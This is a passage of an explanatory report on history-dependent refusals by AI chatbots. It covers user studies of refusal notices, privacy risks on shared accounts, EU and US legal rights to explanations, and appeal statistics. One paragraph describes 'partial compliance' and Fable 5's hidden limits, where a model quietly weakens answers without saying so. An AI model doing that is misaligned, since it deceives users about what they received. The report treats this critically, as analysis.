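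When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could have been due to chance. This is discouraging because history-dependent refusals often come several in a row, and the people who get the most refusals most need an explanation.

However, the study may underestimate what a good notice can do. The reasons were only a few words long, and people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, so the repetition may have irritated them. They also couldn't act on the reasons. A notice about a restricted account can include what to try next, which might still be useful the fourth time someone reads it.

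Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a service has treated someone well.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of refusing. Its 480 participants rated 3,840 responses to requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on the motive, such as a request for classic jokes. Each participant imagined a particular motive, such as compiling a light-hearted book or looking for jokes to use offensively. They then saw either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal.

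Participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals. Refusals with an explanation did better, particularly on transparency, but people reacted least negatively to partial compliance, in which the model gives vague, general information without mentioning that it is holding anything back. Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Participants' imagined motives made little difference to their overall reactions.

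Partial compliance looks a lot like Fable 5's hidden limits. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment may have liked a vague answer because they had no reason to think anyone had weakened it on purpose. Fable users were furious when they found out, and the study can't show how people would react to such a discovery. It also tested only single exchanges, so participants had no conversation history for a notice to cite.

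*You Shouldn't Have Asked* summarises a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. It also mentions 2026 research on mental health support, in which people experienced refusal as part of a relationship rather than as a single event. This finding may be especially relevant when a service has become more cautious because of something the person confided earlier.

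The best evidence about what people do after an explanation comes from social media. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators or automated tools had removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% did not understand why the post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. This is a correlation, and moderators may have tended to explain the removals that were easiest to justify.

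In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to link removal explanations with users' later behaviour, including whether moderators removed their later posts. They concluded that educating users can work better than punishing them. Behaviour is a more convincing outcome than a satisfaction rating. But a Reddit user knows which post was removed and needs only the reason. Someone whose account has built up a risk score may not know which messages counted, so they would need to be told that as well as the policy.

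None of these studies tested an explanation that cites conversation or account history. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper about AI tools for creative writers, notes that research on the content of refusal messages has focused mainly on appeals to norms, such as ethics, and on technical limits, such as gaps in the training data. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put people through the worked example, show each group one of the five notices and record whether they retried, rewrote the request, opened a new chat or asked for a review. They should also ask people what they thought had caused the refusal. Otherwise, someone who got an answer after rewriting the request three times would count as a success even if they had misunderstood why it was refused.

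### When a notice reveals another person's messages

A list of the events a refusal relied on is useful only if the person reading it wrote the earlier messages, which may not be true on a shared account. Suppose someone uses the household's account to ask how to leave a violent partner, then deletes the chat. If the partner later gets a refusal and the notice quotes those messages, this could endanger the person who wrote them. Signs of distress, which ChatGPT can carry from one chat to another, would be similarly sensitive.

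Anyone with access to an account can usually read its chat history, so a notice does the most damage when the person who wrote the chat has deleted it, or when the other person would never have thought to look. Even a vague notice can reveal something. For example, one version of OpenAI's "multiple flags" wording is for biological safety. If two people in a household share the account, the one who didn't ask about biology will know that the other did.

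At work, the notice may go to someone other than the user. OpenAI lets the owner of a company's workspace have alerts about paused agents sent to a server the company runs. API developers can receive warnings about individual user identifiers, and even if an identifier is hashed, the business that created it can normally look up the name. An employee whose legitimate security research triggered a warning might prefer to explain before the employer sees it.

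OpenAI recommends that developers give each user a separate identifier, which reduces the risk that one user's history will appear in another user's notice. A couple who share one ChatGPT login can't use these identifiers, because they are a tool for developers. If a whole organisation loses access because its users have no separate identifiers, the safest notice for ordinary members would give the scope of the restriction and a contact person, but no details of anyone's messages.

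For individual accounts, a service could show the scope and duration of a refusal on screen and reveal the events behind it only after the user signs in again. This protects against a colleague glancing at the screen, but not against a partner who knows the password. Giving the dates and times of the messages instead of quoting them would help more. Whoever wrote the messages would probably recognise them, while another reader would learn only that something had happened at 13:20. That could still identify the writer if only one person was at home then.

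Deleted messages are the hardest case. If deleting a chat also removed its score from the total, nobody would get a notice about messages they could no longer see, but attackers could clear their records by deleting chats. A service could instead keep the score and disclose only that deleted messages had contributed to the refusal. The user would have less information for an appeal, but the notice would not show anyone else what they had written.

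## What the law lets users and regulators demand

OpenAI and Anthropic decide most of what their notices disclose, but the law sometimes entitles users and regulators to more. Two cases show the extent of those rights. In the first, ChatGPT refuses to draw a coffee cup because of an earlier request in the same conversation. In the second, the service in the worked example permanently blocks the account when its total reaches 1.352. Lawmakers wrote few of the relevant rules with chatbots in mind, so the outcome often depends on general questions, such as how seriously a decision affects someone.

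### Access to the data behind a refusal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both cases. Article 15 lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so it should include flags, scores and notes as well as messages. The first user could ask for the transcript and any flag attached to it, and the second for the four requests, their scores and the running total.

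The company has to hand over only the data it still has, which may be the scores without the text. Users may also be unsure whom to ask. When a business builds an app on a provider's model, the business usually decides how to use the data, so its users have to ask the business. But a provider that keeps flags to enforce its own policies may be responsible for those flags.

People can also have inaccurate data corrected. This could help a user whose safety summary wrongly records a threat of violence. A classifier score is harder to correct, because the company can reply that the classifier did produce a score of 0.6.

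### When a refusal counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, lists three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

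In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Michalsons reports that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. Had the court agreed, the lender could not have explained how the score worked, and SCHUFA would not have had to.

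AI services could create the same gap. OpenAI can warn a developer about one user's identifier, and Anthropic's monitoring can alert a business to possible misuse by an employee. If the business almost always blocks anyone the provider flags, the flag might itself count as the decision. The user could then demand an explanation from the provider, which knows how the flag arose. This argument extends the ruling, which concerned credit scores.

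Users will find it harder to show that the decision "similarly significantly" affects them, meaning about as seriously as a legal effect would. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a decision is more likely to qualify if it has a lasting effect, excludes someone or changes their circumstances, behaviour or choices.

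Refusing to generate one picture of a coffee cup almost certainly doesn't affect a user significantly, especially when a new chat would produce it. Blocking an account might, depending on the user. Someone who used the service for recipes can switch to a competitor, but a freelancer might lose saved projects and miss deadlines. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. It found that the decisions affected them significantly and that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

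The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has warned that suspending an account based solely on an algorithm's output may be an automated decision under the GDPR, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Issues First Guidelines on the Interplay Between the Digital Services Act* (2025).

A provider can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person genuinely make the decision. OpenAI's trained reviewers may do this when they examine flagged activity before a ban. The user then gets a human judgement but may lose the right to an explanation of how the automated system worked, because the GDPR requires that explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22.

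A note that a user seemed suicidal is probably health data. Article 22 bars significant automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows them for a substantial public interest. A more cautious reply probably isn't a significant decision, but an automatic ban based on the same note might be.

### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, although the assessment had found her unable to afford the contract.

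The court ruled that people in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula isn't enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

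For the blocked account, such an explanation would resemble a but-for test. To be useful, it would have to include the fact that replacing any two of the three earlier requests would have prevented the block. Testing the requests only one at a time would make the history look irrelevant.

The words "actually applied" matter if the software has a bug. If the service had used a wrong total, as in the earlier example, the published rule should have led to an answer rather than a refusal, so explaining that rule would not explain what happened. The court treated checking the data as a separate matter under the ordinary right of access, so the user would need both the explanation and the stored numbers to find the error.

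An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended that Dun & Bradstreet go further and disclose the formula, the value it assigned to each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's. The list could show whether the company treated similar people alike, but it could also expose their data.

Dun & Bradstreet had cited trade secrets in refusing to disclose more, and Austrian law generally excluded access in such cases. The court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

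An AI provider might use this procedure for a threshold it wants to keep secret from attackers. The authority could examine the full rule, while the user would learn which requests counted toward the threshold and what would have changed the outcome. The ruling did not consider whether disclosure could weaken a safeguard, so a provider might argue for stricter limits on disclosure, but it could not assume that calling the rule confidential would settle what it must disclose.

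The ruling applies only to people subject to an automated decision under Article 22. The user with the coffee cup can ask for their data but probably can't demand an explanation of the filter. Although the case involved a €10 contract, it doesn't establish how small a loss can qualify, because the court wasn't asked whether being refused the contract was significant enough for Article 22.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

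In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would end Article 22's prohibition on automated decisions, which has limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states' compromise text had dropped the change.

The Commission also proposed letting companies reject access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. If this became law, someone who wanted their records to appeal a ban might have to defend their motives.

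None of this had become law by late October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks between the EU institutions would follow. The existing Articles 15 and 22 apply until any agreed changes take effect.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

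The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users more specific rights, but lawmakers designed it mainly for services that carry other people's content. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information for the users who provide it. These services must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content, service or account because information the user provided is illegal or breaks their terms.

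The text that the Council of the EU adopted requires the statement to include the facts and circumstances behind the decision, the rule concerned and the options for redress. Where relevant, it must also give the decision's duration and mention any use of automation. The statement must be as precise as is reasonably possible and allow the user to make effective use of the options for redress. These requirements come close to requiring a notice that lists the events the decision relied on.

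The wording leaves unclear how much detail is enough. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, argued in a complaint about Facebook that a general reference to the terms of service is inadequate. By that standard, OpenAI's notice about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" would probably be too vague to justify a suspension.

The blocked account fits Article 17 well if the chatbot counts as a hosting service. The coffee cup fits less well, because ChatGPT declined to create something new rather than remove something the user had provided. The user could argue that ChatGPT had withdrawn part of its service, image generation in that chat, because the earlier watermark request broke its terms. This argument works better for a history-dependent refusal than for an ordinary one, but it would be weak for a single picture.

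Two further rights apply only to online platforms, which also make users' content available to the public. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't leave complaints entirely to software, and it must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't justify that decision. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees, but the decision isn't binding.

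Article 23 of the DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide clearly illegal content, after warning them. Platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user provided, how serious they were and, where possible, the user's intention. Considering the share would help the security company with 100 false flags among 10,000 legitimate requests a day. But most flagged prompts are not clearly illegal, so a provider that blocks an account for breaking the provider's own policy doesn't have to apply this test.

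### Which chatbot features the Act covers

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT search has 159.1 million EU users, but that most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web. It is unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

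The designation does not give individual users a right to reasons, which still depends on whether the service is a hosting service. The DSA doesn't clearly place search engines in that group. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it should. They point out that ChatGPT stores users' prompts and that its custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users build and share, resemble content on a platform. They acknowledge that legal scholars have not agreed on how to classify search engines.

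For ChatGPT, the position is roughly this:

| Feature | Status | Statement of reasons | Complaints and outside settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Very large online search engine | Only if search engines count as hosting | Probably not |
| Ordinary chat | Disputed; it stores users' messages | Yes, if it counts as hosting | Probably not, because chats are normally private |
| Public catalogue of custom GPTs | Resembles an online platform | Probably | Probably |

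OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all three features, as well as the company's developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It tells users that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't specify which. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions of service in its statistics, but this broad reporting category doesn't prove that the law requires a statement of reasons for every warning.

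Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. The report's overview mentions blocking web addresses in search and taking action against accounts, but it doesn't list the aspects covered, so a blocked Claude user can't easily tell whether Article 17 applies. Anthropic says its EU user numbers are well below the 45 million threshold.

Anthropic lets banned users appeal, wherever they live. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026.

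From January 2027, OpenAI must assess systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These measures could reveal patterns that no single user can detect, such as whether account flags fall disproportionately on people who write in a second language. OpenAI might object that the designation concerns search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that the risk assessment must cover.

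The EDPB (2025) states in draft guidelines that the DSA's complaint and suspension rules leave GDPR rights intact, so a blocked user could request their data under the GDPR and then use it in a DSA complaint.

### The AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires logging, log retention and explanations, but mostly for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Authorities can demand access to the logs.

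Article 12 does not require a field for the reason for a refusal or the earlier events that contributed to it. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 gives more detail, but companies could follow the Act and still keep logs that don't explain a history-dependent refusal. A six-month retention period can also be too short, because an old request may still count toward a total after the company has deleted its log entry.

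Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Most general chatbots fall outside these rules because the high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for. It includes systems intended for hiring, marking exams, assessing credit and prioritising emergency patients. A chatbot for everyday questions has no such purpose, even if one of its refusals has serious consequences, so neither the coffee cup case nor the blocked account case would normally qualify.

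The answer could change if an organisation adapted a chatbot for one of these purposes. Suppose a hospital used a chatbot to prioritise emergency patients, and the chatbot gave a patient a low priority because of flags from earlier chats. The patient could ask the hospital to explain the decision. The hospital would need information from its supplier to answer, but Article 86 does not let the patient demand that information from the supplier.

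These duties also do not apply yet. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported in July that the EU had adopted the AI Act part of the Digital Omnibus but was still negotiating the GDPR changes. The amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so people probably won't be able to use it much until then.

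### What American lenders have to explain

In the United States, the longest-running duty to give reasons drawn from a person's history applies to consumer credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. In many cases, they must also give reasons when they close an existing account or make its terms worse. A lender normally has 30 days to give its reasons or tell the person how to request them.

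Regulation B, which implements the law, requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An acceptable reason might be missed payments on other loans or the number of recent credit inquiries. If the same standard applied to AI services, they couldn't explain a refusal by saying only "because of our cybersecurity policy" or "your account has a high risk score".

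A lender must name the factor that lowered an applicant's credit score but doesn't have to explain how it did so. The details are in the credit report, and under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a report must identify the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. A short notice backed by a detailed file would also suit AI refusals, because the notice could stay readable while the evidence remained available.

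The right to see the file is weaker when a company relies on its own records. A bank that closes a credit card because of the customer's behaviour with that bank must still give specific reasons, but there may be no outside report for the customer to request. An AI provider that counts flags on its own service is in a similar position.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. That limit works for the worked example, which has four relevant requests. It works less well for the user whose requests each score 0.21 and who gets a refusal on the fourteenth. The four largest contributions make up only about 62% of the total. A notice with four reasons would omit ten requests, even though replacing any one of them with a harmless request would have lifted the refusal. For this user, "a long series of borderline requests" would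 be a more accurate reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, has applied these rules to algorithms. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender cannot excuse a missing explanation by saying its model is too complex to understand. In 2023, it added that lenders cannot simply choose the nearest reason on a sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

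This guidance is less secure than the regulation. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as it moved away from regulating through guidance. The requirement for specific and accurate reasons comes from the law and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. But it covers only credit, so neither the coffee cup user nor the blocked user could rely on it.

### What state AI laws leave out

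California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires companies to keep a decision record for each refusal. Users also have no right under these laws to a reason for a refusal, a copy of the record or an appeal, so a developer could comply with both and block an account without explaining why.

California's privacy law is more useful to individual users. Residents can ask many businesses for the personal information held about them, including inferences the business has drawn, so a request might reveal a risk score. Separate rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027, but they cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, not the loss of access to a chatbot.

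### Who may demand what

The table applies these laws to the two cases, assuming each law covers the user and the chatbot has no high-risk purpose.

| Law | Who may demand what, and from whom | One refused image | Blocked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The user: a copy of their data, from the company responsible for it | Yes, if the company still has it | Yes, if the company still has it |
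| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The user: an explanation and usually human review, from the company that made the decision | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the decision was fully automated and serious enough |
| GDPR, Article 58 | A data protection authority: the data and information it needs, from the company | Yes | Yes |
| DSA, Article 17 | The user: a statement of reasons, from a hosting service | Doubtful | Yes, if the chatbot counts as hosting |
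| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | The user: a free complaint and outside settlement, from an online platform | Probably not | Possibly, if the block covers public features |
| DSA, from January 2027 | The Commission and approved researchers: data on systemic risks, from OpenAI | Only as part of a wider pattern | Only as part of a wider pattern |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Authorities: logs, from providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No | No |
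| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person: an explanation, from the deployer of a high-risk system | No | No |
| US credit law | The applicant or borrower: specific reasons, from the lender | No | No |
| California privacy law | The user: personal information, including inferences, from a covered business | Yes, if the business still has it | Yes, if the business still has it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State authorities: reports of serious incidents, from large developers | No | No |

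## Does citing history make a refusal easier to contest?

A user with a legal right to an explanation still has to persuade someone to change the decision. Knowing which earlier events counted could make that easier by showing the user what to dispute, but it could also make it harder by giving them more to dispute.

### The case that it helps

People can't rebut a reason they don't know. Suppose the service in the worked example scored the fourth request fairly but scored the three earlier ones too high. A user who sees only "We can't complete this request" would defend the fourth request, where their case is weakest, and never mention the three mistakes.

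In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model it on due process, the legal principle that people should get notice of a decision and a fair chance to respond. American proposals have mostly tried to regulate whole systems instead, for example through audits. An audit might find that a service wrongly flags 1% of requests, but it wouldn't restore anyone's account. Kaminski and Urban also warn that people can't meaningfully challenge decisions if notice and transparency are missing or badly implemented.

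Knowing about the history can also save people from rewording a request when that can't work. OpenAI warns that "changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed". A user who knew that the account was the problem could ask for a review instead.

A list of events can also expose flags that are out of date or wrong. Someone might recognise questions from a security course that ended a year ago, or find requests from a night when they were asleep and realise that a stranger has their password. The provider may be unable to spot either problem without the user's help.

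### The case that it doesn't

Citing history turns a dispute over one refusal into a dispute over several past events. Suppose the user convinces a reviewer that the first request was harmless, and the reviewer removes that request's flag. The total at the fourth request falls from 1.352 to 1.096, which is still high enough for the service to refuse it. If the fourth request's own score stands, the user has to overturn two of the three earlier flags to reverse the refusal.

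How much this matters depends on the strength of the user's case. The table assumes that every challenge has the same chance of success and that the results are independent:

| Chance of winning each challenge | Chance of overturning two flags after challenging only two | Chance of overturning at least two after challenging all three |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 22% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 90% |

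If the refusal depended on a single flag, the user's chance of overturning it would be the figure in the first column. Needing to overturn two of three flags therefore lowers the chance for people whose challenges usually fail and raises it for people whose challenges usually succeed, as long as they dispute all three. Many people won't do that if each challenge needs a separate form. The results of the three challenges are also unlikely to be independent. If the classifier misclassified all three requests because it had no information that the user was testing their own company's network, one letter from the company might overturn all three flags.

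The list of earlier events can also distract the user from an easier way to contest the refusal. If a reviewer cut the fourth request's own score from 0.6 to 0.2, the total would be 0.952 and the service would answer the request. No other single correction can lift the refusal, so a notice that listed only the history would mislead the user.

The user may also be unable to see the evidence. A provider can keep a flag for years after deleting the text that triggered it. Anthropic lets banned users export their data but may restrict the export, depending on the violation. There are good reasons to withhold instructions for a weapon, but the user might then have to defend a conversation from memory to a reviewer who has the transcript.

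Someone other than the account holder may have sent the flagged requests. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company said it lost its account although it had used the API only for three small website demos (chat, search and recommendations). It suspected that someone had stolen one of its keys, but its appeal failed. These claims come only from the company. OpenAI asks people who appeal for the dates of any suspected unauthorised access, which are hard to provide if the notice contains no dates. A list of times would have let the company compare the flagged requests with its own server logs. But if it had kept no logs, a longer list would only have made it look more guilty.

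A long record can also sway the reviewer. Kaminski and Urban write that people may trust machine decisions too much and then be biased against challenges to them. If one faulty rule produced all twenty flags on an account, they are little better evidence than a single flag, even though they look strong to a reviewer.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

No published study appears to have tested whether people win more appeals when an AI company cites their history. Anthropic does publish how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. Anthropic (2025) began with figures for the second half of 2024, and later reports bring the series up to June 2026:

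| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns | Overturns as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

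The overturn rate roughly tripled in 2026, but it covers only people who appealed, so it isn't an error rate. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, Anthropic would have made about 42,000 mistakes in that half-year, or 0.4% of its bans. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the total would be about 1.2 million. Spammers with hundreds of accounts probably don't bother to appeal, which would make the second figure far too high. Reviewers may also reject valid appeals, which would make the first too low.

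The figures mix bans with different causes. In August 2025, Anthropic named violations of its usage policy as the only ground for a ban. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. It's unclear whether the company had started counting more types of bans or was only describing them more fully. Someone who gets a ban overturned by proving that they live in a supported country may have been banned for reasons unrelated to their requests.

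Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold between the last two half-years, while overturns rose about 25-fold. The faster rise in overturns could be due to a faulty detection rule that caught many innocent people, more generous reviewers, or a better appeal form. Anthropic also doesn't say whether each period's overturns come from that period's appeals. If someone appealed in December 2025 and won in January 2026, the appeal and the overturn could appear in different rows, and this mismatch matters when the numbers are growing so fast.

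We also can't tell from the table what each person knew about the reason for their ban. To measure the effect of citing history, Anthropic could randomly give some banned users a list of the relevant events and others only the policy category. It should compare the share of people in each group who got their accounts back, not the share of appeals that succeeded. A clear list of violations might persuade users who broke the rules not to appeal, which would raise the success rate even if no more people got their accounts back.

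### When an appeal can't help

Some decisions have no working appeal. In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation still stated that the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a change since. Developers choose the identifiers, so a developer who believed a user's claim that the block was a mistake could issue a new one. But OpenAI asks developers to keep blocked users out, so an honest developer would have to either leave the mistake in place or do something that looks like evasion.

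People with their own OpenAI accounts have more options. They can appeal warnings as well as suspensions and closures, so they can dispute a warning before it contributes to a ban. Each decision can have its own appeal link, so someone who has received both a warning and a suspension has to use the link for the decision they want OpenAI to review.

Some users may also be unable to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's requires users to log in with the banned account, which may be impossible if a thief has taken over the account. OpenAI offers a form for people who can't open the email containing their appeal link.

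An appeal may also take longer than the restriction lasts. OpenAI's temporary loss of access to advanced cyber models appears to last seven days. In *API Appeal stuck in escalation for 2.5 months*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Tom (2026) described a wait more than ten times as long. One unverified case can't show how long appeals usually take, but Anthropic has also warned that a recent launch and more email were slowing its replies. In the worked example, the restriction can end within minutes, once the user has sent two harmless requests.

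Such an appeal can still help a user who has regained access, because the flags can count toward the next restriction. If a company closed these appeals as pointless once access returned, mistaken flags behind short restrictions would stay on the record.

### Disputing a credit report

People have been disputing credit records, and decisions based on them, for decades. In the best-known study of errors, published by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2013, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a study associate who helped them find and correct possible mistakes. One in four found errors that might affect their credit score. Of those who filed disputes, four in five got some change to their report. This is good evidence that letting people see their history exposes mistakes, although ordinary consumers don't have an expert helping them.

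The corrections often made little difference to the score. About one in five participants had an error corrected, but only slightly more than one in ten saw their score change, and only about one in 20 saw it change by more than 25 points. Similarly, removing one flag in the worked example makes the record more accurate, but the service still refuses the request.

Disputes about records can also overwhelm the people who review them. According to the US Senate Commerce Committee, consumers contacted the credit agencies Equifax and TransUnion more than 60 million times from 2014 to 2016 to dispute their reports. In that period, consumers disputed about 224 million items, so a typical dispute probably covered several. ProPublica (2026) reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. Checking every item by hand would have left each worker about half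 a minute per item. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

More recent figures suggest that the first dispute often doesn't settle the matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers more than 4.6 million complaints that the bureau sent to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion between January 2024 and June 2025. In about 52% of them, the consumer reported incorrect information or a problem with an investigation, and had already tried to fix it with the company.

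About 90% of consumers reported an earlier dispute, but Equifax confirmed one in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. So people who wanted to correct their record could end up arguing about whether they had ever disputed it. An AI service could avoid this by adding every challenge and its outcome to the decision record.

Even a precise explanation and good evidence may not be enough to get an error corrected. ProPublica describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She knew which entry was wrong, and the loan's account manager had confirmed in writing that she wasn't responsible, but the credit agencies still refused to remove it. After her fourth attempt, TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the request had not come from her. Better notices would not have helped Sheppard,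 because the problem was how poorly the agencies reviewed her disputes.

Outside pressure seems to affect that quality. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, after the Trump administration sharply reduced the bureau's work. Equifax, which had just agreed to a legally binding settlement over its handling of disputes, had no similar decline.

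The CFPB gives a more favourable account. The three agencies reported changes in response to 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. The bureau says the agencies defined such changes differently, which makes their success rates hard to compare. It blames much of the growth in complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools, some of which dispute accurate information in bulk. An AI company that made flags very easy to challenge could also receive bulk challenges, and honest users would have to wait longer for a review.

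### Strikes on social platforms

Social platforms are another comparison, because many count violations as strikes and increase the penalties as strikes add up. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, issued its first decision about an account ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta had banned an Instagram user who had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a journalist's picture with a bullseye over her face. The account's many strikes had already brought it close to an automatic ban, but Meta acted early because of the threats.

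The Oversight Board upheld the ban. It considered the earlier strikes "relevant, albeit not dispositive", since they showed that the user had ignored repeated warnings. Limiting the weight of a long record in this way is sensible, because the latest posts were serious enough to justify a ban by themselves. The same reasoning couldn't justify the refusal in the worked example, where the fourth request would have been accepted without the history.

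Strike systems have an advantage over hidden scores because users can learn about each violation when it happens. Meta told the Board that it notifies users when it removes a post and links to the relevant policy. The banned user had also lost the ability to broadcast live 10 times. He had many signs that his record was getting worse and could have objected while the events were recent.

Many other users reported a much less orderly process. The Board received more than 750 eligible comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Some said that strangers had taken over their accounts, and others said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so we can't tell how common these problems are. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* (Skeadas,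 Ferentinos and colleagues) argues that users feel powerless and grow resentful when platforms penalise them without explanation.

Meta's published rules also contradicted each other. One page said users could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, while another said ten strikes. A user with seven strikes could know their full history and still be unable to tell whether Meta had made a mistake.

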